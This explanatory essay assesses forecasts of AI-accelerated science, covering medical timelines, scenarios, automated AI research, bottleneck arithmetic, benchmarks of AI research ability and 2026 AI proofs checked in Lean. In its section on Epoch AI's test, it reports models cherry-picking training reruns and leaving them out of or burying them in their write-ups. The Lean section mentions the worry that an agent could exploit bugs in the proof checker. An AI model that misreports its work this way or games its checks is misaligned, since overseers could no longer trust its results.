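Some of these forecasts go beyond a century of normal progress. Amodei supports the cancer forecast by pointing out that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. But at that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take about 148 years. The lifespan forecast is even weaker. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, mostly because fewer people died young. Doubling it again would require slowing ageing itself, as Amodei recognises.

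He responds to the objection that trials take too long by arguing that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. A drug that works very well can get through faster, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 did in nine months. He thinks such drugs could realistically go from start to finish in about a year.

That is plausible for a vaccine against a disease that is spreading quickly, because unvaccinated volunteers soon start to fall ill and researchers can compare them with the vaccinated ones. It is much less plausible for a drug that prevents Alzheimer's. Even if the drug works well, researchers must wait years to see who stays healthy, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei hopes that AI will find better signs of this kind for ageing, but scientists would have to test those discoveries too.

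Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI arrives. On what he called an aggressive timeline, his whole list of medical advances would come true 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be considerably further off. If it arrives in one year, the list would be complete between 2032 and 2037. Even his fastest timeline therefore puts the full set of advances after 2030, though some could come sooner.

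Amodei is less sure about who would benefit. He guesses that perhaps half of the health gains could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but only with a huge effort from governments, charities and companies.

### Hassabis and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly said on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within the next decade or so. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AI to design drugs, so he knows the field well and has a commercial interest in optimism about it.

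Like Amodei's forecast, his date depends on much faster trials. At the average pace of past trials, a drug that entered its first human trial on the day of the interview would win approval around October 2035. That leaves no time to discover the drug, let alone to find drugs for every other disease.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced targets of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and said the company might completely fail to meet them. The first date has passed, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI qualifies as a research intern. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 went far beyond what anyone would expect of a human intern, but success in mathematics doesn't show that an AI can run a research project in another field.

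Company leaders' predictions are worth checking, because a company can work towards its own target and announcing one can help it attract investors and staff, but these aren't good reasons to ignore the predictions. Company leaders did well in Todd's scoring of forecasts about AI itself, but that is weak evidence that they can predict when diseases will end.

### What scenarios can and cannot tell us

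A scenario is a detailed story about one possible future. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) contains five, which officials can use to test whether a policy would work in different circumstances.

The office began with the questions it considered most important and most uncertain, such as how capable AI will become and how many people will be able to use the best systems. For the first version, in 2023, it chose five of these questions and two extreme answers to each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed combinations whose answers didn't make sense together, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 version has six questions and new stories, and rates each answer from 1 to 5.

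The table shows the capability and distribution ratings. A distribution score of 5 means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and everyone can afford the best systems, while a 1 means that a few companies and countries control the best systems.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | What AI does for science by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | Supports many advances but has few new ideas |
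| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | Supports many advances but has few new ideas |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Helps drive major advances in biotechnology, materials and energy |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Helps drive major advances in biotechnology, materials and energy |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | Compresses decades of breakthroughs into years |

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have equally capable AI but very different access to it. In Transformation Economy, two US companies make the leading systems. AI is cheap for most purposes, but the best systems remain very expensive for research that needs a lot of computing power. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about 18 months behind. A university laboratory could therefore have good AI for writing and coding but be unable to afford the AI that makes discoveries.

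In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems. Close allies, including the UK, get limited access several months after the US government, and the public has to wait several months more.

In mathematics, AI has already moved beyond the lowest capability score, which describes systems that "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios could still accurately describe biology or materials science in 2030.

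*The future of AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) is another set of scenarios, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It sorts possible futures by how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many control it, and has five main stories with two endings each.

In the Plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026, investors lose interest, and small, cheap models spread widely. Progress clearly hasn't leveled off. In the Big AI scenario, a few US companies dominate. In one ending, a European competitor gives users an alternative. In the other, US companies suspend their services in the European Union during a dispute over regulation.

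An ending called Licensed utopia has the most detailed plan for sharing the gains. After a serious AI incident, countries sign a treaty that allows only licensed companies to build the most advanced systems. These companies pay a 25% tax, and the treaty countries divide the money according to population and development needs. By late 2032, AI has brought promising advances in cancer research, superconductors and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Countries outside the treaty get no share of the tax, and many people worry about the power of the licensed companies.

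None of these scenarios comes with a probability, and the UK Government Office for Science says it did not estimate how likely its five are. Giving each of the five a 20% chance would be a mistake, because experts chose them for variety, not likelihood. They also overlap, and the future could combine parts of several or move from one to another.

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as described. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Licensed utopia requires an incident, a treaty, a technical solution to AI deception, a tax and several scientific advances, so it is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. It can still help a government prepare for a treaty or a tax.

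### When AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, attaches dates and probabilities to its predictions. One milestone it forecasts is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

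The next change, in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, was much larger. All the update's authors now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. By contrast, LEAP's median expert had expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it came this century, though LEAP used a different definition.

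The group's reasoning depends on a feedback loop. AI first takes over the programming, so researchers can set up experiments faster, and then learns to judge which experiments are worth running. Researchers use the results to build a better AI, which does both jobs better and helps build its successor sooner. Eventually the company can put millions of copies of a very capable AI to work on biology, materials or energy.

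How fast the loop runs depends on what AI can't speed up. In an invented example, a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The first four generations then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 months in all. But if 4 of the original 12 months are taken up by experiments that need a fixed amount of computing time, and each generation halves only the remaining time, the four generations take 12, 8, 6 and 5 months, or 31 in all, and no later generation can take less than 4 months. A fixed step like this can hold progress to a rapid but steady pace when it would otherwise keep accelerating.

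The AI Futures Project differs from more cautious forecasters in assuming that AI can greatly speed up AI research without a matching increase in computing power. AI might do this by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. In 2025, Epoch AI saw no particular reason to expect faster progress in algorithms, and its forecast treats computing power as the main limit. But it listed the automation of research among the most credible reasons its trends might break.

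The scenarios differ on how much automating AI research would speed up progress. In the UK's two middle scenarios, AI does much of the research on AI, but shortages of computing power and data limit the gains. In the Take-Off scenario, automated research leads to rapid self-improvement. Even in the Centre for Future Generations' take-off scenario, AI at first doubles the pace of work on algorithms but raises the overall pace of innovation by only 50%, because companies can't run enough experiments at once.

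The November update rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company. This is better evidence for a feedback loop than a rising test score because it concerns the research itself. But a speed-up today doesn't show that the next one will be larger, and one company's experience may not be typical.

Extending these forecasts from AI research to other sciences requires separate evidence. If AI that can replace the best AI researchers arrives in 2027, mathematics could benefit almost immediately. Medicine would still need experiments and trials, and even Amodei allows 5 to 10 years for those after powerful AI arrives.

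The table lists the main dated predictions and their conditions. It leaves out the scenarios because their authors didn't offer them as forecasts.

| Breakthrough | Forecaster | Date given | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves FrontierMath | Epoch AI | As early as 2027; models reached 94% in September 2026 | Trends in test scores continue |
| AI answers open-ended questions about biology procedures | Epoch AI | By 2030 | Trends in test scores continue |
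| AI can replace the best human AI researchers | AI Futures Project | 2027 | No large deliberate slowdown |
| A true automated AI researcher | OpenAI | March 2028 | A company goal that it says it may miss |
| Nearly all infectious diseases preventable or treatable; 95% less cancer; Alzheimer's preventable | Amodei | 5–10 years after powerful AI, or 2031–2036 on an aggressive timeline | Powerful AI arrives soon and everything goes right |
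| The end of disease | Hassabis | Maybe within a decade or so of April 2025 | None stated, but it would need much faster trials |

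## How much AI can speed up research

The medical forecasts of Amodei and Hassabis depend on how much sooner a whole project finishes when AI speeds up part of it. If the steps happen one after another, the project's total time is the sum of the time each step takes, and the gain from AI is often smaller than people expect.

### Adding up the steps

Suppose the first step of a project takes time t₁ without AI, and AI makes it s₁ times as fast, and so on for each later step. Then:

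total time = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

A step that AI can't help with has a speed-up of 1, so it keeps its full length.

A hypothetical drug needs 5 years of work before human trials and then 7 years of trials and review. These are round numbers, and real timelines vary a lot.

| What AI speeds up | Years before trials | Years of trials and review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 7 | 12 |
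| Early work, twofold | 2.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Early work, tenfold | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Early work, without limit | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Trials and review only, twofold | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Early work tenfold, trials and review twofold | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

A tenfold speed-up cuts the early work from five years to six months. Trials and review still take seven years, so the 12-year project becomes only 1.6 times as fast. Even if the early work took no time at all, the project would be only about 1.7 times as fast unless the trials changed too. To make the whole project ten times as fast, a company would have to finish trials and review in 1.2 years, even with no time spent on the early work.

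Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the steps that don't get faster limit how much a whole process can speed up. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) applies this law to AI research and argues that if many hard bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts AI can do would bring only a small overall gain. The gain could still be large if AI can speed up most of the work. If AI can speed up half of a project a hundredfold, the whole project becomes about twice as fast. If it can speed up 90% of the project that much, the whole project becomes about nine times as fast.

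The formula also assumes that the number of steps stays the same, but AI could reduce it by choosing better experiments. This would save time even on steps that AI can't speed up directly. A team designs an experiment, runs it and uses the results to design the next one. If each design takes one week and each experiment three, 20 rounds take 80 weeks. Instant designs would cut this to 60 weeks. If the AI also chose better experiments, so that the team needed only 10 rounds, the work would take 30 weeks, even though each experiment would still take three.

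### Speed and volume

AI can produce more candidates as well as produce them sooner. If a company puts 10 drugs into trials and each has a 10% chance of success, it can expect one success. With 100 equally good drugs, it can expect ten, and its chance of at least one success rises from 65% to nearly 100%. But if the trials take 7 years, the first success still arrives after 7 years.

Starting more trials can increase the number of new drugs approved each year, even if each trial takes just as long. If companies start ten times as many equally good trials every year, then 7 years later they will get ten times as many new drugs approved every year. Amodei's estimate of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years depends partly on this kind of increase, with many more discoveries under way at once.

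All this requires someone to pay for and run the extra tests. A company that can run only 10 trials at a time will leave the other 90 drugs waiting. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI can propose many new drug molecules, but experiments remain slow and expensive, and scientists are unlikely to test an AI's hypothesis without good reason to expect a finding. The extra candidates may also be worse. If the average chance of success falls to 2%, 100 trials would produce two successes on average, at ten times the cost of the original 10.

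Raising the success rate is more useful. If AI can pick drugs with a 30% chance of success instead of 10%, 10 trials should produce three successes instead of one, at no extra cost. A higher success rate can also save time when trials have to run one after another. A small company that can afford only one two-year trial at a time would need an average of 10 trials, or 20 years, to get one success at the 10% rate. At 30%, it would need between three and four, or a little under 7 years.

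AI could also shorten the tests themselves, for example by finding drugs that work better. A trial that needs 1,200 patients, recruits 50 a month and follows each for a year takes 36 months, with 24 to recruit everyone and 12 more to follow the last patient. If the drug worked twice as well, the trial would need about 300 patients, because the number needed falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. Recruitment would then take 6 months and the whole trial 18. Each patient would still need a year of follow-up, unless researchers found an earlier sign that reliably predicted the outcome. Automated laboratories could shorten the experiments that come before the trials.

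### Three tests of AI as a researcher

Using the formula requires knowing which steps of research AI can do, and how well. The best evidence comes from research on AI itself, because those experiments run on a computer and can be finished in hours. In 2026, three groups tested how well AI can do this research and got very different results.

The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well AI models choose experiments and learn from them, but not how well they write the code. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, a second AI (always Claude Opus 4.8) programs and runs it, and the tested model reads the report and decides what to do next. The eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

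Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same programming assistant and the same limits, but without AI help in designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts, so it could typically reach the same result with less than half the computing time. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

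This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If that pace continued, and if the tasks were representative of work at leading AI companies, the result would strengthen the case for a feedback loop in AI research. Newer models reach decent results much faster, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up.

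*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method for training language models and asked them to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times as much as in TasteVal, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their inventions with a recent method invented by people that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

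GPT-5.6 Sol's method made training slower, and after Epoch AI adjusted for this, it achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs and picked out good results, so luck made their methods look better than they were. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out. Researchers using such a model would have to check everything it reported, which would use up some of the time it saved.

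Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, fell short of the human method even though they had probably seen it in their training data. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the original paper, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

The third test had no score for the AI to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model and additional money for experiments. Their task was to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference.

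The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses, close to those the researchers had started with, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

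AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. One grader, David Africa, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents did much better at engineering. With almost no help, they ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and wrote code to reproduce their results. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

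With only two papers, this test can't show how often agents would fail. The graders also knew AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. But a repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

### Why the results differ

Model quality doesn't explain most of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8, which did badly in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best human experts. But the tasks were very different. In TasteVal, models were given the problem and the scoring rule, and could usually find out within ten minutes whether they had made progress. In the third test, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

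To test the importance of the score directly, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring rule on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be partly due to chance, and the comparison disadvantages the model because the human experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the drop is what one would expect if a quick, reliable score replaces much of the judgement a task would otherwise require.

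Another difference is how much invention the tasks required. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Most tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained a component new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent any either. TasteVal therefore shows that AI can beat experts at getting more out of known ideas within 40 hours of computing, but it doesn't show that AI can match them when a problem needs a new idea.

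Each result also depends on which human work the AI is compared with. Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match it if they started from scratch with 3,000 hours of computing. A score of 15% is therefore poor compared with a successful paper, but might be less poor compared with an average researcher.

Studies in other areas also find that models are better at working on a given question than at choosing one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about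 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that work but fell far short on concrete approaches. This is weaker evidence of bad judgement, because a proposal can be good even if nobody pursued it that year.

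Most of these tests used models that are no longer the strongest. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the testing organisation METR that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. But the newest models still fall short on some work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

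For now, it seems reasonable to assume a large speed-up for steps with a quick and reliable check, such as programming or improving a measured score, and a much smaller one for choosing problems and deciding when an answer is good enough. That also fits the results in mathematics, where the great open problems were already chosen and a computer can check a proof.

### What scientists report

Tests like these measure what AI can do by itself, but most scientists use it as an assistant. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied this use for Google and Google DeepMind, with researchers from MIT and other universities. They analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of more than 600 scientists.

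Nearly half the scientists in the survey use AI every day. They use general-purpose models mostly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions and data in their own fields. On average, they reported saving almost 7 hours a week, most of which they spent on further research.

A scientist who can now do 40 hours of work in 33 works about 1.2 times as fast, which is close to the top of Epoch AI's older estimate of a 10–20% gain on desk work. But the scientists estimated the savings themselves, nobody timed them, and Google sells the product in question. Another reason for caution is that one of the most careful of the seven studies of software engineers cited by Epoch AI found that AI slowed people down.

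Researchers also spend some of the saved time checking what the AI produced. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, interviewed Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, and reports further figures from the survey of 637 British and American researchers. Among those who save time with AI, 88% spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and nearly half spend more than a quarter. If the 7 hours don't already account for checking, someone who spends a quarter of them on it gains a little over 5 hours.

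Codreanu doesn't expect the work of checking results to disappear as models improve, because trials and repeated experiments are part of how science works. Checking a result in mathematics means reading a proof or running a program, but in a physical science it may mean doing the experiment the AI was supposed to help with.

The survey also shows the effect of speeding up only some steps. Of the researchers, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly a quarter of all respondents, and about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering, said experiments or data collection now held them back most.

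A backlog can be useful because a laboratory with 50 ideas and time to test five can choose the best five. The benefit depends on how well it chooses, and the survey didn't measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses. Codreanu thinks AI could help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value, but the evidence about AI's research judgement suggests that scientists shouldn't leave the ranking to AI alone yet.

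*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a similar pattern of use in more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. Of the scientists the researchers surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But people who signed up for a research version of ChatGPT are likely to be optimists, and faster reading and writing can't by itself shorten an experiment.

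### The strain on checking

Scientists also have to check each other's work, and AI will probably give them more to check. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that the biggest question for research funders and policymakers is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas, and that peer review needs help to keep functioning.

Peer review in AI research was already under strain. According to Kirgis and colleagues, submissions to AI conferences have grown so fast that papers often go to reviewers who aren't experts in the subject. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

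Both experiments predate ChatGPT's release, so AI chatbots didn't cause the problem, but Kirgis and colleagues expect the growing number of AI-generated papers to make it worse. One remedy would be faster checking, which Lean provides for proofs, but few other fields have a similar tool.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Even if AI made every step faster, discoveries might become harder to make. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) set out the best-known evidence for this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divide progress into two parts:

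growth from new ideas = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means how much growth each researcher's work brings. Economic growth in the United States has been roughly steady for decades while the number of researchers has risen enormously, so productivity must have fallen. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that it halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep growing at the same rate. The same pattern appears in computer chips, where doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

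Suppose AI has the same effect as a sudden tenfold increase in researchers. Growth from new ideas would at first be ten times as fast. If research productivity kept halving every 13 years, and the number of researchers then stayed the same, growth would return to its old rate after about 43 years. But the boost probably wouldn't last that long. If ideas become harder to find because people have already found the easier ones, faster discovery uses up the easy ones sooner. In a simple model of this effect, the first halving would take about 2 years instead of 13.

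Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, replies that AI changes both halves of the equation. First, if an AI agent can work as an independent researcher, a company can add researchers by building data centres, so their number no longer depends on how many talented people a country can train. Smith cites an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of American research lowered the average ability of researchers by 37% to 53%, because the most able people had tended to go into research already. Adding copies of an AI model doesn't lower average ability, because every copy is equally able.

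AI could also raise research productivity. A human scientist needs decades of education and then years of reading to reach the edge of what is known, and this takes longer as knowledge grows. An AI model can take in the literature much faster and show scientists where the open questions are. If part of the fall in research productivity comes from diluted talent and longer training rather than a shortage of good ideas, AI could reverse that part.

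Some people doubt that there is a shortage of ideas. *Ideas aren't getting harder to find* (Mastroianni, 2022) rejects the claim that earlier scientists made all the easy discoveries. The long delay before biologists saw that CRISPR could edit genes gives this view some support.

Smith makes a good case that research could speed up a lot for some years, and he accepts that diminishing returns may eventually come back. But his argument depends on AI agents that can work as independent researchers. On the evidence of 2026, they can do so in parts of mathematics and on problems where results can be clearly scored, but not yet reliably elsewhere. Adding researchers, whether human or AI, also can't make a two-year experiment finish in one year. In biology, a large increase in AI researchers would lengthen the list of things to test more than it would speed up the testing, unless the AI also chose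 better tests.

### More output and more progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that science produces far more papers than it used to without making faster progress, and that AI could make this worse. Universities and funders reward scientists for publishing, so scientists may use AI to publish more instead of understanding more. Other scientists would then have more to read and more errors to find. Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up paper production to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

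Codreanu's survey gives the argument some support. About half the researchers said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If AI makes a routine paper quick to write but does little for a risky idea, a scientist who needs publications has more reason to choose the routine paper. Yet most of the same researchers said that AI had given them more access to ideas from other fields and made research in their field more ambitious. Both could be true, since a researcher can admire ambition in general and still choose a safe project before applying for a job.

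One reply is that good AI tools can widen the range of topics scientists study. In a comment on the newsletter Programmable Mutter, a Google DeepMind employee cites a study of AlphaFold that the company supported financially. The study found that AlphaFold had helped researchers determine the structures of proteins in less-studied areas. The employee has an obvious interest in the matter, but the mechanism makes sense, because working on a neglected protein is less risky when a prediction gives researchers a useful start.

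Paper counts are a poor guide to what AI adds to research. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a large advance in mathematics even if thousands of thin papers appeared in the same month, and a drug that works would likewise be an advance in medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that extra papers aren't progress in themselves. Their worry is most serious in fields where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a plausible one, because reviewers there may have to read twice as many papers to find the same number of good ones.

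## Mathematics, computer science and cryptography

AI-driven discovery reached mathematics and theoretical computer science before medicine mainly because checking a proof is much faster than running a trial in patients. When checking takes little time or money, an AI model can fail on most attempts and still be useful, because its failures do little harm and are rarely mistaken for successes. In a March 2026 conversation published by OpenAI, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, thought AI could help with the many less famous open problems, especially where solutions can be verified reliably, and six months later it was also solving famous ones.

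### Proposing, checking and revising

An AI agent that works with Lean repeats a few steps:

1. Write the theorem in Lean, using definitions from its shared library, Mathlib.
2. Propose an argument and break it into small claims, called lemmas.
3. Write Lean code for a lemma and run the checker, which either accepts it or returns an error at a particular line.
4. Repair the faulty step, or drop the approach and try another.
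5. When every lemma passes, check the whole proof.

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, expect that in much of future research the proof checker Lean will weed out bad reasoning as the AI works. Some of the 2026 results used Lean only at the end. OpenAI's agents spent about 88 hours finding their solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 translating it into Lean, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Developers can also use Lean in training, by rewarding a model for each proof that passes, without paying anyone to mark its work.

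The process can fail on most problems and still produce many results. On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. It counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

If every attempt costs $500, including the failures, and about one in 11 produces a result, each result costs about $5,400. If every attempt also needed a $10,000 laboratory test, each result would cost about $113,000, or 21 times as much, even with an equally capable model and the same success rate. A chemist with a long list of untested molecules is in roughly this position.

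Companies don't always report failed attempts. OpenAI put the cost of the computing behind ten results from the summer at roughly $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving.

The hardest problems cost far more. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI increased the number of agents from about 100 to as many as 10,000. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and used millions of dollars of computing. OpenAI had assigned the agents all six unsolved Millennium problems, and they solved one.

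### What Lean does not check

Lean checks that a proof follows from the definitions, not that the theorem is the one mathematicians had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has worked with Lean for years, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean for "natural numbers" gets a statement that compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

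That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

Reading the statement can be a lot of work. In October the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in that theorem, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable for a complete list, because a wrongly defined entry would probably leave a gap and make the proof fail.

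The code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who sees "with Lean code" could easily assume that it did. Three papers without Lean code had to be retracted because of a sign error.

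Finally, Lean itself can have bugs. A small program called the kernel checks every proof, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding faults in it. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a fault instead of proving the theorem. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try this without being told to. He wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and volunteers used it on the Riemann hypothesis alongside several other checkers.

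The Riemann proof also avoided doubts about whether its formal statement was correct. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how mathematicians added the hypothesis to Mathlib. They did this long before anyone had a proof, so they could not have written the statement to fit one.

Even a very long Lean proof is easier to check than a long human one. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician made public Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems within hours. Without a formal version, experts have to decide whether each problem is fatal, which can take months.

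### What AI proved in 2026

In May an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* calls this the first time AI alone had solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

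The Navier–Stokes result followed in September. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's proof, checked in Lean, shows that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make it "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations becomes infinite at some point after a finite time. Scientific American notes that this is impossible in nature, so the result reveals a limit of the equations, though not one that gives reason to distrust ordinary weather forecasts.

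Critics complained that the specially designed force exploited a loophole in the problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's November result answers that complaint because it needs no force. But they had not yet published the crucial computer calculations by the end of the month, the Taiwanese journalist 陳 (2026) reports in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*.

On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, and they formalized the proof in Lean the next day. Waves can focus very strongly, as light does at the bright spot under a magnifying glass. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that the most extreme focusing can last only very briefly, so that at a typical moment the wave is much more spread out. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019 (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*), and the new proof covers every dimension.

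The local smoothing conjecture implies two other central conjectures. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a space can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it, and Stein's restriction conjecture concerns waves built from a limited set of frequencies. Mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025.

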